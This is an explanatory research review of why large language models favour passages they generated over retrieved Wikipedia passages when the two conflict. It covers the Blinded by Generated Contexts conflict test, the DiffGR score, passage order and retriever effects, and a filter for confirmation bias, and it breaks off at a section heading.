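# Why language models prefer context they generated over retrieved passages

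## Background: answering questions from retrieved and generated passages

A large language model can answer a factual question from its weights alone or with the help of a passage placed in its input beside the question. In most systems that use a passage, it comes from an existing collection of documents, such as Wikipedia, and is called retrieved context. In others, a language model first writes a background passage for the question, which is called generated context. Some systems supply both. When the two passages disagree, several models tend to give the answer found in the generated one, even when that answer is wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) reported this for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*. The reason is harder to establish and depends on how each kind of passage is produced.

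### Answering from text in the input

A program joins an instruction, a passage and the question into one string of text, and the model continues the string with an answer. *Generate rather than Retrieve* (Yu, Iter et al., 2022) used the instruction "Refer to the passage below and answer the following question". The model's weights do not change, so the passage affects the answer only because the model computes each next word from all the text before it. Unless someone adds a label, the string contains no indication of where the passage came from or how far to trust it.

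A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer with no passage in the input, and is named after the parameters (weights) that hold it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this "parametric memory" with a "non-parametric" one, a searchable index of text that people can inspect and replace. The paper also compares closed-book answering (no passages) with open-book answering (with retrieved passages). On one set of questions, the best closed-book model compared, with 11 billion parameters, scored 36.6%, while the open-book system scored 44.5% with an answering model of 400 million. A model can still use parametric knowledge when it is given passages. On questions where none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, the open-book system still got 11.8% right.

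Those percentages are exact match scores, which are easy to compute. An answer counts as correct if it is identical to an entry on a list of acceptable answers after normalisation, which typically removes capitalisation, punctuation and articles. Oh and Thorne (2023) point out in *Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering* that this method often misses correct answers that are worded differently, so some answers marked wrong are correct but not on the list.

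Two question sets recur throughout this research. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) consists of real, anonymised Google queries whose answers annotators marked on Wikipedia pages. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) has 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts, with evidence documents that the researchers gathered separately. Yu, Iter and colleagues count an average of about 14 acceptable answers per question in TriviaQA, including aliases, compared with 1.8 in Natural Questions, so exact-match scoring is more lenient on TriviaQA.

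### Three arrangements

Tan and colleagues name the parts of a question-answering system by their jobs. The retriever finds passages in a corpus, the generator writes a passage for the question, and the reader produces the answer. With *q* for the question, the arrangements are:

- retrieval-augmented: answer = reader(*q*, retrieved passage)
- generation-augmented: answer = reader(*q*, generated passage)
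- hybrid: answer = reader(*q*, retrieved passage, generated passage)

One model can serve as both generator and reader, in two separate calls. The term "generator" can be confusing in the older literature, because Lewis and colleagues use it for the answering model.

The retrieval-augmented arrangement is by far the most common. Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026), in *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, still describe it as a dominant paradigm for tasks that need a lot of knowledge. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, found that a simple version, which retrieves passages and reads them in their original document order, matched or beat two more complex multistage pipelines on several benchmarks.

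### How a corpus becomes passages

A retriever has to choose among millions of passages in a moment, so most of its work happens in advance. In the system of Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, known as DPR, one neural network turns every passage into a list of 768 numbers before any question arrives. A second network does the same for the question, and the score of a passage is the dot product of the two lists:

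sim(*q*, *p*) = E_Q(*q*) · E_P(*p*)

The highest-scoring passages go to the reader. Because the networks encode meaning, DPR can match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* with a sentence about the "villain" Sauron, which a keyword method such as BM25 would be likely to miss. But the retriever can only select from existing passages, and their wording and where they start and end were fixed before anyone asked the question.

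Karpukhin and colleagues prepared their passages as follows, and their corpus became the standard one for the field:

1. Take a copy of English Wikipedia from 20 December 2018 and strip out tables, infoboxes, lists and disambiguation pages.
2. Run the remaining text of each article together into a single block.
3. Cut the block after every hundredth word, with no overlap between pieces.
4. Put the article's title in front of each piece.

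This gave 21,015,324 passages. The articles were split by word count, regardless of sentences, paragraphs or section headings. Suppose a 250-word article has a sentence running from word 92 to word 115. The first passage ends nine words into that sentence, and the second begins with the other fifteen. The last 50 words are too few to fill a passage. *Pre-processing Matters! Improved Wikipedia Corpora for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Tamber, Pradeep and Lin, 2023), which rebuilt the corpus, reports that the original fills such a remainder by looping back to the start of the article. The third passage would therefore contain the article's last 50 words followed by its first 50.

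Tan and colleagues give a real example. The question is what the Allies in the First World War called the line that the Germans knew as the Siegfried Line. The retrieved passage contains the right answer, the Hindenburg Line, about halfway through. It then moves on to the Second World War and breaks off at "The second, commonly known in German as the".

The 100-word passage length goes back to *Multi-passage BERT* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2019), which tried several sizes on another question set. Exact match was 34.8% with single sentences, 35.5% with 50 words, 35.7% with 100 and 34.8% with 200. These small differences are a weak basis for a convention. Overlapping the passages by half mattered far more in the same experiments, raising the score to 40.4%. Wang and colleagues explained that a hard cut can separate an answer near the boundary from the text that makes sense of it. Karpukhin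 and colleagues nevertheless saw no advantage in overlap, and in their preliminary trials fixed-length passages also beat natural paragraphs. Fixed-length passages without overlap stayed in use because they scored well with the retrievers and readers of 2020, and those readers were much weaker than current models.

Other papers try to split articles less abruptly. *Dense Hierarchical Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021) splits each section of an article separately to avoid "abruptly broken and unnatural passages". *Dense X Retrieval* (2023) adds whole sentences to a passage until the next one would take it past 100 words. This ensures sentence completeness, meaning that a passage begins and ends at sentence boundaries, but not semantic completeness, meaning that the passage forms a finished whole. For example, six intact sentences from the middle of an argument are not semantically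 complete. Tamber and colleagues used overlapping windows of six or eight sentences and gained more than one point of exact match over previous work on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA. However, they also restored the tables, infoboxes and lists and changed how they trained the retriever, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to the better splitting.

### Writing the passage instead of finding it

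GenRead, the method of Yu, Iter and colleagues, does not use a corpus. It first prompts a language model with the instruction "Generate a background document to answer the given question", followed by the question. It then gives the generated document and the question to a model, which writes the answer. In the basic version, the same model, a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, does both steps.

The generated passage helps even though it contains no information that the model lacked. Yu, Iter and colleagues suggest that this is because writing a document resembles what a language model does in training, which is to continue ordinary text, so it draws out knowledge that asking for a two-word answer leaves unused. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) classes GenRead as a "parametric" way of adding to the input, because the passage comes from knowledge stored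 in the model's parameters.

The gain was real for the models of the time. These are the exact match scores of InstructGPT, without any training on the question sets, by the source of the passage:

| Passage in the input | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 57.5 |
| Retrieved by Contriever | 18.0 | 51.3 |
| Retrieved by DPR | 29.1 | 53.8 |
| Retrieved by Google search | 28.8 | 58.8 |
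| Generated (GenRead) | 28.0 | 59.0 |

A generated passage helped about as much as a Google result. The model did worse with a passage from Contriever, a retriever that needs no labelled training questions, than with no passage. DPR had an advantage because it was trained on these same question sets. Later models do not always benefit from their own explanations. Yu, Heyman and colleagues tested seven open models on medical exam questions with each model's own explanations inserted. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 3.7 points for five models and fell for the other two.

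In probability terms, the chance of an answer *a* is a sum over every document *d* that the model might have written:

p(*a* | *q*) = Σ p(*a* | *d*, *q*) · p(*d* | *q*)

Nobody can compute that sum, so GenRead generates one document, choosing the most likely word at each step, and uses it in place of all the others. If that document is wrong, the reader sees no alternatives. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Merging Generated and Retrieved Knowledge for Open-Domain QA*, checked 100 generated passages for Natural Questions by hand. Of these, 94% contained a plausible answer, but 51% of those answers were incorrect. Generated passages also become outdated because the model's knowledge ends with its training data, whereas a retrieval corpus can be updated with new documents.

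### The right answer that disappears

The argument for combining retrieved and generated passages is that they fail in different ways. Retrieved Wikipedia passages are usually true but may not address the question, while generated passages nearly always address it but may be false. Yu, Iter and colleagues trained a reader for each question set and found that merging the two sources scored 5.7 points higher on average than using DPR passages alone.

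Adding generated passages to the input also turns some correct answers wrong, which average accuracy does not show. One question in Zhang and colleagues asks who played Charlotte in season 4 of the television series *The Strain*. The retrieved passage, from the article on Rhona Mitra, says that she did. The generated passage names Alexandra Breckenridge, and the reader answered Breckenridge when given both. To see how common this was, Zhang and colleagues selected questions from Natural Questions where the two kinds of passage probably conflicted and the retrieved passages contained the right answer. Of those that a reader got right from retrieved passages alone, it got 16% wrong when generated passages were added.

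That figure needs careful interpretation because the readers were small models trained on the task, the questions were chosen for conflict, and 84% of the correct answers were preserved. Zhang and colleagues also report that 65% of the answers on these questions appeared word for word in some generated passage, which they take as a sign of preference. This is weak evidence because their selection only required more than a fifth of the passage pairs to conflict, and some of the other generated passages may also have contained the right answer.

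Still, the lost answers need an explanation, because the reader had already shown that it could extract the information from the first passage, and it failed only when a second was added. Tan and colleagues started from the same observation in large general-purpose models with no special training for the task, and found that these models follow the generated passage in most such conflicts.

### Candidate explanations

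Researchers have considered four broad kinds of cause:

- **Agreement with parametric knowledge.** A generated passage often states what the reader would have answered unaided, and readers may favour text that agrees with them, a tendency that Xie and colleagues named confirmation bias in 2023.
- **Similarity to the question.** A generated passage tends to resemble the question more closely, in shared words or in meaning, which may make its answer easier to pick out.
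- **Completeness.** A generated passage forms a finished whole, while a retrieved one is a piece cut from a longer text, and readers may make less use of fragments.
- **Authorship or style.** Readers may respond to the manner of model-written text, or of their own text in particular, whatever it states.

In ordinary passages, these features occur together. For the Siegfried Line question, the generated passage that Tan and colleagues print opens by repeating the question almost word for word and answering "Westwall". The answer is wrong, and the passage's second sentence dates the construction of that line to 1936–1940, long after the war in question. But the passage comes from a model's parametric knowledge, echoes the question, reaches a proper conclusion and reads like model prose. The Wikipedia passage has none of these features. If a reader answers "Westwall", we cannot tell from that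 choice alone which of the four features produced it.

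## The conflict test: which passage does the model follow?

When a model is given two passages, its answer alone rarely shows which one it used. The passages may agree, both may be wrong, or the model may have answered from its weights. Tan and colleagues therefore devote most of the design of *Blinded by Generated Contexts* to finding questions where the retrieved passage leads a model to one answer, the generated passage leads the same model to another, and only one answer is correct.

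### Building the dataset

The starting pool was 12,367 questions from Natural Questions and 20,150 from TriviaQA. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in their June 2023 versions, and the chat versions of Llama 2 with 13 billion and 7 billion parameters. In the basic form of the test, one model is both generator and reader. The procedure for each model and question was:

1. Take the passage from Wikipedia that the retriever Contriever ranks first.
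2. Have the model write a background passage for the question, of about the same length.
3. Have the model answer the question twice, once from each passage alone.
4. Keep the question only if each answer appears word for word in the passage it came from. Drop it if the model evaded with a reply such as "unknown".
5. Compare both answers with the list of acceptable answers, and keep the question only if exactly one is correct.
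6. Put both passages in the input, in random order, and have the model answer again.

The length control in step 2 matters because readers may favour longer passages, as Xie and colleagues suggested in 2023. Without a target length, the models wrote more than 250 words, while a retrieved passage has 100 words plus a title. Tan and colleagues added a target to the instruction. GPT-4 kept to it, but the other models did not, so the researchers tried several targets and used the one that brought the passages closest to the retrieved length. On Natural Questions, the retrieved passages then averaged 107.3 words and the generated ones between 104.0 and 110.1, depending on the model. Tan and colleagues put the average discrepancy below 3%, though Llama 2 7B's passages were 3.1% shorter than the retrieved ones on Natural Questions and 3.5% shorter on TriviaQA. Although the averages are close, the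 two passages for a given question can still differ in length, because generated passages vary much more than retrieved ones.

Step 4 is meant to make answers traceable. If the model's answer is not in the passage, it probably came from the weights, and the question can't show which passage the model follows. But an answer can appear in a generated passage and still be what the model would have said without one, since the same weights produced both. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, points out that this design doesn't separate whether the model wrote a text from whether the text agrees with its existing belief. The check also confirms only that an answer is in its own passage, without testing whether it is absent from the other. For example, a passage about Pakistan moving its capital from Karachi to Rawalpindi could contain both a right and a wrong answer to a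 question about the capital.

Step 5 splits the remaining questions into AIG, where only the generated passage gives the correct answer, and AIR, where only the retrieved passage does. One AIR question asks for Pakistan's capital between 1959 and 1967, while Islamabad was being built. The retrieved passage mentions a temporary move to Rawalpindi, the correct answer, but the passage GPT-3.5 wrote names Karachi. Given both passages, GPT-3.5 answered Karachi. An AIG question asks for the most successful British solo artist in the United States. GPT-3.5 wrote a passage about Elton John, the correct answer, while the retrieved passage is about Jay Sean and a narrower record for male British "urban" artists. GPT-3.5 answered Elton John.

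Between 12% and 28% of the questions remained after the selection, depending on the model and the question set. GPT-4 had the fewest conflicts because it more often got the right answer from either passage.

Exact match scoring probably creates some false conflicts. If a model's passage gives a correct answer in words that aren't on the list of accepted answers, the question can end up in AIR even though both passages are right, and the model isn't wrong to follow the generated one. This should happen more on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA, which accepts many more wordings of each answer. The results on the two datasets are very similar, so false conflicts cannot account for much of them.

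### Scoring the choice

The score uses the answers from step 3. Let ρ_gen be the share of final answers identical to the answer that the model gave from the generated passage alone, and ρ_ret the share identical to its answer from the retrieved passage alone. Then:

DiffGR = (ρ_gen − ρ_ret) / (ρ_gen + ρ_ret)

For GPT-4 on the AIR half of Natural Questions, ρ_gen is 0.738 and ρ_ret is 0.174:

DiffGR = (0.738 − 0.174) / (0.738 + 0.174) = 0.564 / 0.912 ≈ 0.62

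A score of 1 means that the model always follows the generated passage, and −1 means that it always follows the retrieved one. Adding 1 to the score and halving the result gives the generated passage's share of the answers that match either passage, so GPT-4's score of 0.62 means that it followed the generated passage in 81% of those cases.

A perfect reader would score 1 on AIG and −1 on AIR. A reader that could not tell correct answers from wrong ones and had no preference would score about 0 on both. Because a high score on AIG can reflect accurate reading, the evidence for a bias comes from AIR, where every answer taken from the generated passage is wrong.

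The formula leaves out answers that match neither passage's answer. For GPT-4 on this set, they make up the remaining 9%.

### Results with one model in both roles

The four models answered 71% to 95% of AIG questions correctly by exact match, but only 15% to 22% of AIR questions. They had answered all of these AIR questions correctly when the retrieved passage was the only one in the input.

The next table gives the shares behind these results, in percent. The last column is DiffGR on AIR, worked out from the shares.

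| Model and question set | AIG: follows generated (right) | AIR: follows generated (wrong) | AIR: follows retrieved (right) | AIR: neither | DiffGR on AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Natural Questions | 91.3 | 73.8 | 17.4 | 8.8 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 91.8 | 70.8 | 14.7 | 14.5 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B, Natural Questions | 89.7 | 72.2 | 18.1 | 9.7 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 70.4 | 61.5 | 20.7 | 17.8 | 0.50 |
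| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 93.9 | 76.5 | 17.6 | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 93.5 | 73.3 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 0.61 |
| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 90.7 | 72.1 | 19.2 | 8.7 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 79.7 | 65.6 | 21.0 | 13.4 | 0.51 |

On both question sets, all four models followed the wrong generated passage roughly three to five times as often as the correct retrieved one. But GPT-4 had some ability to detect a wrong passage. On Natural Questions, it followed its own passage in 91% of cases when the passage was right and 74% when it was wrong. Llama 2 7B had less of this ability, with rates of 70% and 61%.

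The rows don't show that the strongest models are the most biased, and they can't be used to rank the models, because each model has its own set of questions, selected by its own answers and paired with its own passages. The AIR questions for GPT-4 are ones where it wrote a false passage, and it probably gets such questions wrong for different reasons than a 7-billion-parameter model does. DiffGR can also reverse the order of two models. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 scores higher than GPT-4 although GPT-4 followed the wrong passage more often, because GPT-3.5 gave more answers that matched neither passage and the formula ignores those.

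### Passage order and the choice of retriever

Models can be sensitive to which passage comes first. Random order stops this from favouring one kind of passage overall, but it does not show how large the effect is. Tan and colleagues measured it for GPT-3.5 on the test questions only, to save money. DiffGR on AIR was:

| Order | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Generated passage first | 0.699 | 0.682 |
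| Retrieved passage first | 0.665 | 0.556 |
| Random | 0.691 | 0.586 |

Passage order made almost no difference on Natural Questions. The AIR half of the test set has 279 questions for this model, so the gap between 0.699 and 0.665 is only four or five answers. Order mattered more on TriviaQA, where the model followed the generated passage in 84% of the decided cases when it came first and 78% when it came second. Order alone doesn't explain the preference on either dataset.

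Later work finds stronger position effects when there are more passages. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, estimated how much each passage contributed to a model's response by comparing how probable the response was with different combinations of passages in the input. On questions about different people or things that share a name, the first passage accounted for 69% of the total contribution in Llama 3.1 8B, even though these inputs averaged almost three passages. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) also found a bias towards early evidence. A system that always puts generated text first could therefore show a larger preference for it than this test, which randomized the order, suggests.

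Contriever's first passage is sometimes barely relevant, so the model might follow any better passage. Tan and colleagues rebuilt the AIR half for Llama 2 7B twice, once with passages retrieved by BM25, the keyword method, and once with passages that human annotators had marked as containing the answer. DiffGR was 0.507 with BM25, 0.502 with Contriever and 0.466 with the human-labelled passages.

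The human-labelled passages are the more useful comparison because they stand in for a perfect retriever. Using them reduced the generated passage's share of the decided cases only from 75% to 73%. But AIR includes only cases where the model found the right answer in the retrieved passage, so it already excludes unhelpful ones. The comparison shows that the preference persists with an ideal retriever on questions that pass this filter, but it gives little information about how often an ideal retriever would produce a conflict.

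### Could the preference be a sensible bet?

Following the generated passage would be reasonable if it were usually right. A reader that cannot tell which of two conflicting passages is correct, but has learned that one kind is more reliable, does best by following that kind every time, even when the advantage is small. AIR alone cannot rule out this explanation, because it contains only cases where the generated passage is wrong.

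For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, the generated passage is right in 1,120 of the 1,883 conflicts (AIG), and the retrieved passage is right in the other 763 (AIR). A reader that always followed the generated passage would therefore score 59%. GPT-4, which strongly preferred its own text, gave the correct passage's answer to 1,022 AIG questions and 133 AIR questions. That is 1,155 of 1,883, or 61%, slightly better than always following the generated passage.

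The same calculation for all four models, in percent:

| Model | Natural Questions: always follow generated | Natural Questions: achieved | TriviaQA: always follow generated | TriviaQA: achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.5 | 61.3 | 71.5 | 72.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 69.6 | 70.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 51.9 | 55.2 | 58.8 | 61.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.7 | 45.9 | 54.1 | 52.8 |

The achieved scores are a little too low because they count only answers identical to the one the model gave from the correct passage, which excludes correct answers worded differently.

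The conflict results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 look less irrational than their AIR scores suggest. These models generated better passages than Contriever retrieved, so relying on their own passages helped them answer correctly. On TriviaQA, the generated passage was right in about 70% of their conflicts.

Favoring the generated passage gives Llama 2 7B almost no advantage on Natural Questions. The generated passage is correct in 1,423 of the conflicts (AIG) and the retrieved one in 1,381 (AIR), so always following the generated passage would be right about half the time. The model still followed the generated passage in 66% of these conflicts and the retrieved one in 16%. The remaining 18% of its answers matched neither passage's answer, which also contributed to its low score of 46%. Its preference for the generated passage therefore needs an explanation other than that passage's odds of being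 correct.

The models' preference is also hard to explain as a bet on which passage is right, because it hardly changes when the odds do. When GPT-4 read passages written by Llama 2 7B, the generated passage was right in only 600 of 2,227 conflicts on Natural Questions (27%), yet GPT-4 still showed a clear preference for generated text on AIR. The results on human-labelled passages were similar. However, the models had little information for judging the odds. They saw one question at a time, with no record of which source had been right before and no statement of where the passages came from, so they could rely only on their training and the text itself.

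*Cite Pretrain* (2025) describes hybrid systems that combine a model's internal knowledge with retrieved text. These systems relied more on internal knowledge when retrieval was noisy, as they should if they were betting sensibly on the better source. On questions where only the internal source was right, one of them reached 58.2% accuracy, while using the retrieved text alone scored zero by definition. The test by Tan and colleagues did not vary source reliability within a single setup, so it cannot show whether GPT-4 was following a learned bet or a fixed habit when it read its own passages.

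### What the design leaves open

AIR includes only questions where exactly one of the two passages is right, so errors are much more common in it than in ordinary use. GPT-4 followed a wrong generated passage on 563 of the AIR questions from Natural Questions, which is 4.6% of the 12,367 questions in the pool. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because step 4 also removed some real conflicts. Even so, these errors lower a complete system's accuracy by only a few points, far less than the 80% failure rate on AIR.

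The test also uses only one passage of each kind, a limitation that Tan and colleagues acknowledge. Most systems supply several retrieved passages, and several of them may contain the same correct answer. How that would affect the preference is hard to predict. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models on conflicting information and found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a preference for the more credible one. This suggests that three retrieved passages that agree might outweigh one generated passage. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, models also favoured paraphrased repeats over independent evidence when nothing in the input conflicted. But when the passages openly contradicted each other, the models resisted repetition much better and began to favour distinct information.

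The passages in the test have no source labels. Schuster and colleagues found that models preferred information attributed to governments or newspapers over information attributed to individuals or social media, so a retrieved passage marked as coming from Wikipedia might do better than an unmarked one. The two kinds of passage are formatted differently, though. In the examples that Tan and colleagues print, the retrieved passage begins with the words "Title" and "Content", while the generated passage starts with its first sentence. Nobody has shown that this affects the result, but a reader could in principle use it to tell the passages apart.

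The instruction is also very restrictive. It limits the answer to "just one entity" and ends with "The answer is", so the model has to answer immediately and cannot point out that the passages disagree or work through which one is more plausible. *Astute RAG* (2024) describes a different hybrid system, in which the model writes passages from its own knowledge, compares them with the retrieved passages over several rounds, and weighs how reliable the conflicting information is before giving its final answer. The test by Tan and colleagues measures what a model does by default with a bare instruction, which many simple systems still use.

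Finally, the questions have short factual answers, mostly names, places and dates. In a summary or a long explanation, a model can include both versions, so it may follow each passage to some degree. Tan and colleagues make no claim about such tasks.

### Tests on newer models

All four models in the original test date from 2023, and models have improved enormously since then. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the test, with one retrieved and one generated passage, on a model released in 2025 or 2026.

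*Align Documents to Questions* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to rerunning the test on models from 2024. It gave two reader models a correct retrieved document together with an incorrect generated one, which corresponds to the AIR half. Llama 3 8B answered 19.4% of Natural Questions and 17.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly, while Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 16.1% and 14.2%. These figures are similar to the 15% to 22% of the 2023 models, so one more generation of small open models brought no visible improvement.

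Accuracy does not obviously justify these models' preference for generated context. Outside the conflict test, Llama 3 8B answered 42.6% of Natural Questions correctly from retrieved documents alone and 39.1% from a generated document alone. Questions answered correctly from both sources add equally to both scores, so the difference must come from questions answered correctly from only one. In these conflicts, the retrieved documents therefore led to the correct answer more often. The same holds for Mistral 7B and for TriviaQA, although the margins are as small as 0.6 points. These scores come from five retrieved passages, however, and a single retrieved passage may lead to the correct answer less often.

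The low scores alone do not establish that the preference is a "stylistic bias", as Li and colleagues call it, because the generated documents differ from the retrieved ones in more than style. The researchers also tested a newer model, GPT-5 mini, but only on ordinary question answering with retrieved documents, so its behaviour in the conflict test is unknown.

Other recent work covers related problems. *RAG Collapse* (2026) examines what happens to a model's responses when it retrieves documents it wrote itself. Yang and colleagues come closer to the question of conflict. They tested models from 2025 on a dataset of 5,781 examples of conflicting evidence, some involving misinformation. For part of the misinformation set, they took evidence from research abstracts and had GPT-5 write contrary evidence in a matching style, including references to experiments. GPT-5 was correct on 61.5% of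 the misinformation examples, Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 54.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 38.6%.

Stronger models still make many mistakes when passages disagree. But Yang and colleagues do not report the errors by who wrote the passage the model followed, and the passages' matching style removes part of the contrast between model-written and human-written text. A model could score badly on this set without preferring generated text, for instance by trusting whichever passage comes first.

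## Removing cases where the passage agrees with the model's own answer

Models might prefer generated passages because these agree with their parametric knowledge, which would be confirmation bias. Tan and colleagues tested this by removing the questions where such agreement was possible and checking whether the preference remained.

### Where the explanation comes from

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, studied eight models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and the early-2023 version of ChatGPT. They used two question sets: PopQA, which has about 14,000 questions built from the Wikidata database, and StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions take several steps of reasoning. For each model they did the following:

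1. Ask the question with no passage, and have the model give an answer with background information supporting it.
2. Replace the answer with another of the same type, such as a different person (or reverse it, for true-or-false questions), and have ChatGPT write a passage supporting the replacement.
3. Check with a separate language model that each passage supports its answer.
4. Show the model its own background passage alone, and drop the question if its answer changes.
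5. Show both passages in random order, and have the model choose between the original answer, the replacement and "Uncertain".

The score is the original answer's share of the choices between the two answers, so 50% means no preference.

The models usually gave up their original answers when all the evidence opposed them. Given two opposing passages on PopQA, ChatGPT kept its answer in 3.7% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.9%. With one passage on each side, the figures rose to 43.0% and 65.4%. Most of this rise would also occur in an unbiased model, because the original answer now has a passage supporting it, though Xie and colleagues describe the result as strong confirmation bias. Only the excess over 50% is evidence of bias. By that standard, GPT-4 clearly prefers its original answer and ChatGPT does not.

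The evidence is strong for GPT-4 and weaker for Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 scored between 61% and 63% whichever passage came first, and it still kept its original answer half the time when given one supporting passage and two opposing ones. Llama 2 7B averaged 58.4%, but it scored 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second, so the order mattered far more than whether a passage agreed with the model's answer.

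ChatGPT wrote the opposing passages for every model, so GPT-4 was choosing between its own text, which agreed with its answer, and ChatGPT's text, which didn't. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of authorship for GPT-4. ChatGPT doesn't have this problem because it wrote both of the passages it chose between, and it kept its original answer in only 43.0% of cases on PopQA and 50.0% on StrategyQA.

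This comparison counts against agreement as the main cause, at least for that model, but the passages supporting the replacement answers may have been persuasive enough to hide a mild preference for agreement. ChatGPT had instructions to make up evidence for those answers, and some of the results were very assertive. One passage cites an official French government website as evidence that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France. With two passages on each side, some of them written by people, ChatGPT's score rose to 63.3% on PopQA but stayed at 48.9% on StrategyQA.

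### The three-way filter

Tan and colleagues asked each reader the questions from their conflict dataset with no passage in the input. They kept only the questions where this closed-book answer, the answer from the generated passage and the answer from the retrieved passage were all different. For example, GPT-3.5 answered Karachi from its own passage about Pakistan's former capital and Rawalpindi from the retrieved one. The filter would keep that question only if GPT-3.5 gave a third answer, such as Islamabad, without a passage.

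The table covers AIR, the half of the dataset where only the retrieved passage gives the correct answer. Each model reads passages it generated itself. The three middle columns are percentages of the remaining cases.

| Model and question set | Cases before → after | Follows generated | Follows retrieved | Gives closed-book answer | DiffGR before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Natural Questions | 763 → 342 | 66.1 | 18.7 | 2.1 | 0.62 → 0.56 |
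| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 857 → 457 | 67.8 | 12.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 → 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B, Natural Questions | 1,336 → 841 | 69.9 | 18.7 | 1.4 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 1,381 → 1,002 | 60.4 | 21.2 | 2.2 | 0.50 → 0.48 |
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 681 → 180 | 76.7 | 13.9 | 2.8 | 0.63 → 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 1,042 → 322 | 72.1 | 16.2 | 1.6 | 0.61 → 0.63 |
| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 2,091 → 1,020 | 72.6 | 17.8 | 2.0 | 0.58 → 0.61 |
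| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 2,604 → 1,538 | 66.3 | 18.4 | 3.1 | 0.51 → 0.57 |

The filter removed 47% of GPT-3.5's cases on Natural Questions and 55% of GPT-4's, yet the preference for generated passages barely changed. If the models followed these passages only because they matched the closed-book answer, the preference should have disappeared. The results support Tan and colleagues' conclusion that confirmation bias is not the primary cause. Their claim that it is "not a key factor" is stronger and harder to justify.

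The models almost never returned to their closed-book answers, but the filter makes this likely. It keeps a question only if the model abandoned its closed-book answer both when it read the generated passage alone and when it read the retrieved passage alone. It would be odd for the model to return to that answer after reading both.

### Why the score could stay the same even if agreement matters

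The small change in DiffGR may not mean that agreement has little effect. Confirmation bias would push the reader towards whichever passage matches its closed-book answer, and the filter removes questions where that is the generated passage as well as questions where it is the retrieved one. If the bias acts in both groups, its effects partly cancel in the unfiltered score, so removing both groups may hardly change it. Comparing the two groups would measure the effect directly, but Tan and colleagues do not report them separately.

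The published counts allow a rougher check, since subtracting the surviving cases from the original ones gives the results for the removed cases. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 followed the generated passage in 80% of the removed cases and 66% of the surviving ones. For GPT-3.5, the rates were 74% and 68%, and both Llama models had smaller gaps in the same direction. On TriviaQA, the rates for removed and surviving cases differed by at most two percentage points for every model.

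The gap on Natural Questions is consistent with agreement adding to the preference. There is no such gap on TriviaQA, perhaps because models know more of those answers without a passage, so their closed-book answers would more often match the correct retrieved passage. This evidence is only suggestive, since the removed questions could also differ in other ways, such as difficulty.

### The questions that survive

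When the same model generates and reads the passage, the filter keeps only questions where the model's direct answer differs from the answer in the passage it generated. If the model knew the answer firmly, it would probably give the same answer both times, and the filter would remove the question. The model's knowledge is therefore likely to be weak or divided on the remaining questions, where confirmation bias should also be weakest.

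In their fourth step, Xie and colleagues dropped questions where a model changed its answer after reading its own background passage, which happened in 2.3% of cases for Llama 2 70B on PopQA and 16.6% for Vicuna 33B. This kept firmer answers, whereas the filter of Tan and colleagues tends to keep unstable ones. GPT-4 may therefore favour agreement when it knows a fact well, and something else may drive its preference on the surviving questions.

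A single closed-book answer is also weak evidence of what a model knows. In *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give four paraphrases of a question about who sings the Christmas song "Mary Did You Know". Llama 2 7B answered "Mark Lowry" to three and "Brandy Clark" to the other. If the closed-book question used the wording that produced "Brandy Clark" and the generated passage named Lowry, the filter would treat the passage as disagreeing with the model, even though Lowry was the model's usual answer.

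A similar problem arises when a model gives two answers similar probabilities, such as 40% and 35%. The closed-book answer will be the first, since Tan and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, which selects the most likely next word at each step. A generated passage naming the second answer would pass the filter, even though the model's parametric knowledge supports that answer almost as strongly.

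Semantic entropy, one measure of this internal disagreement, captures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes it but concludes that the field still needs new measures.

### When the author and the belief are the same

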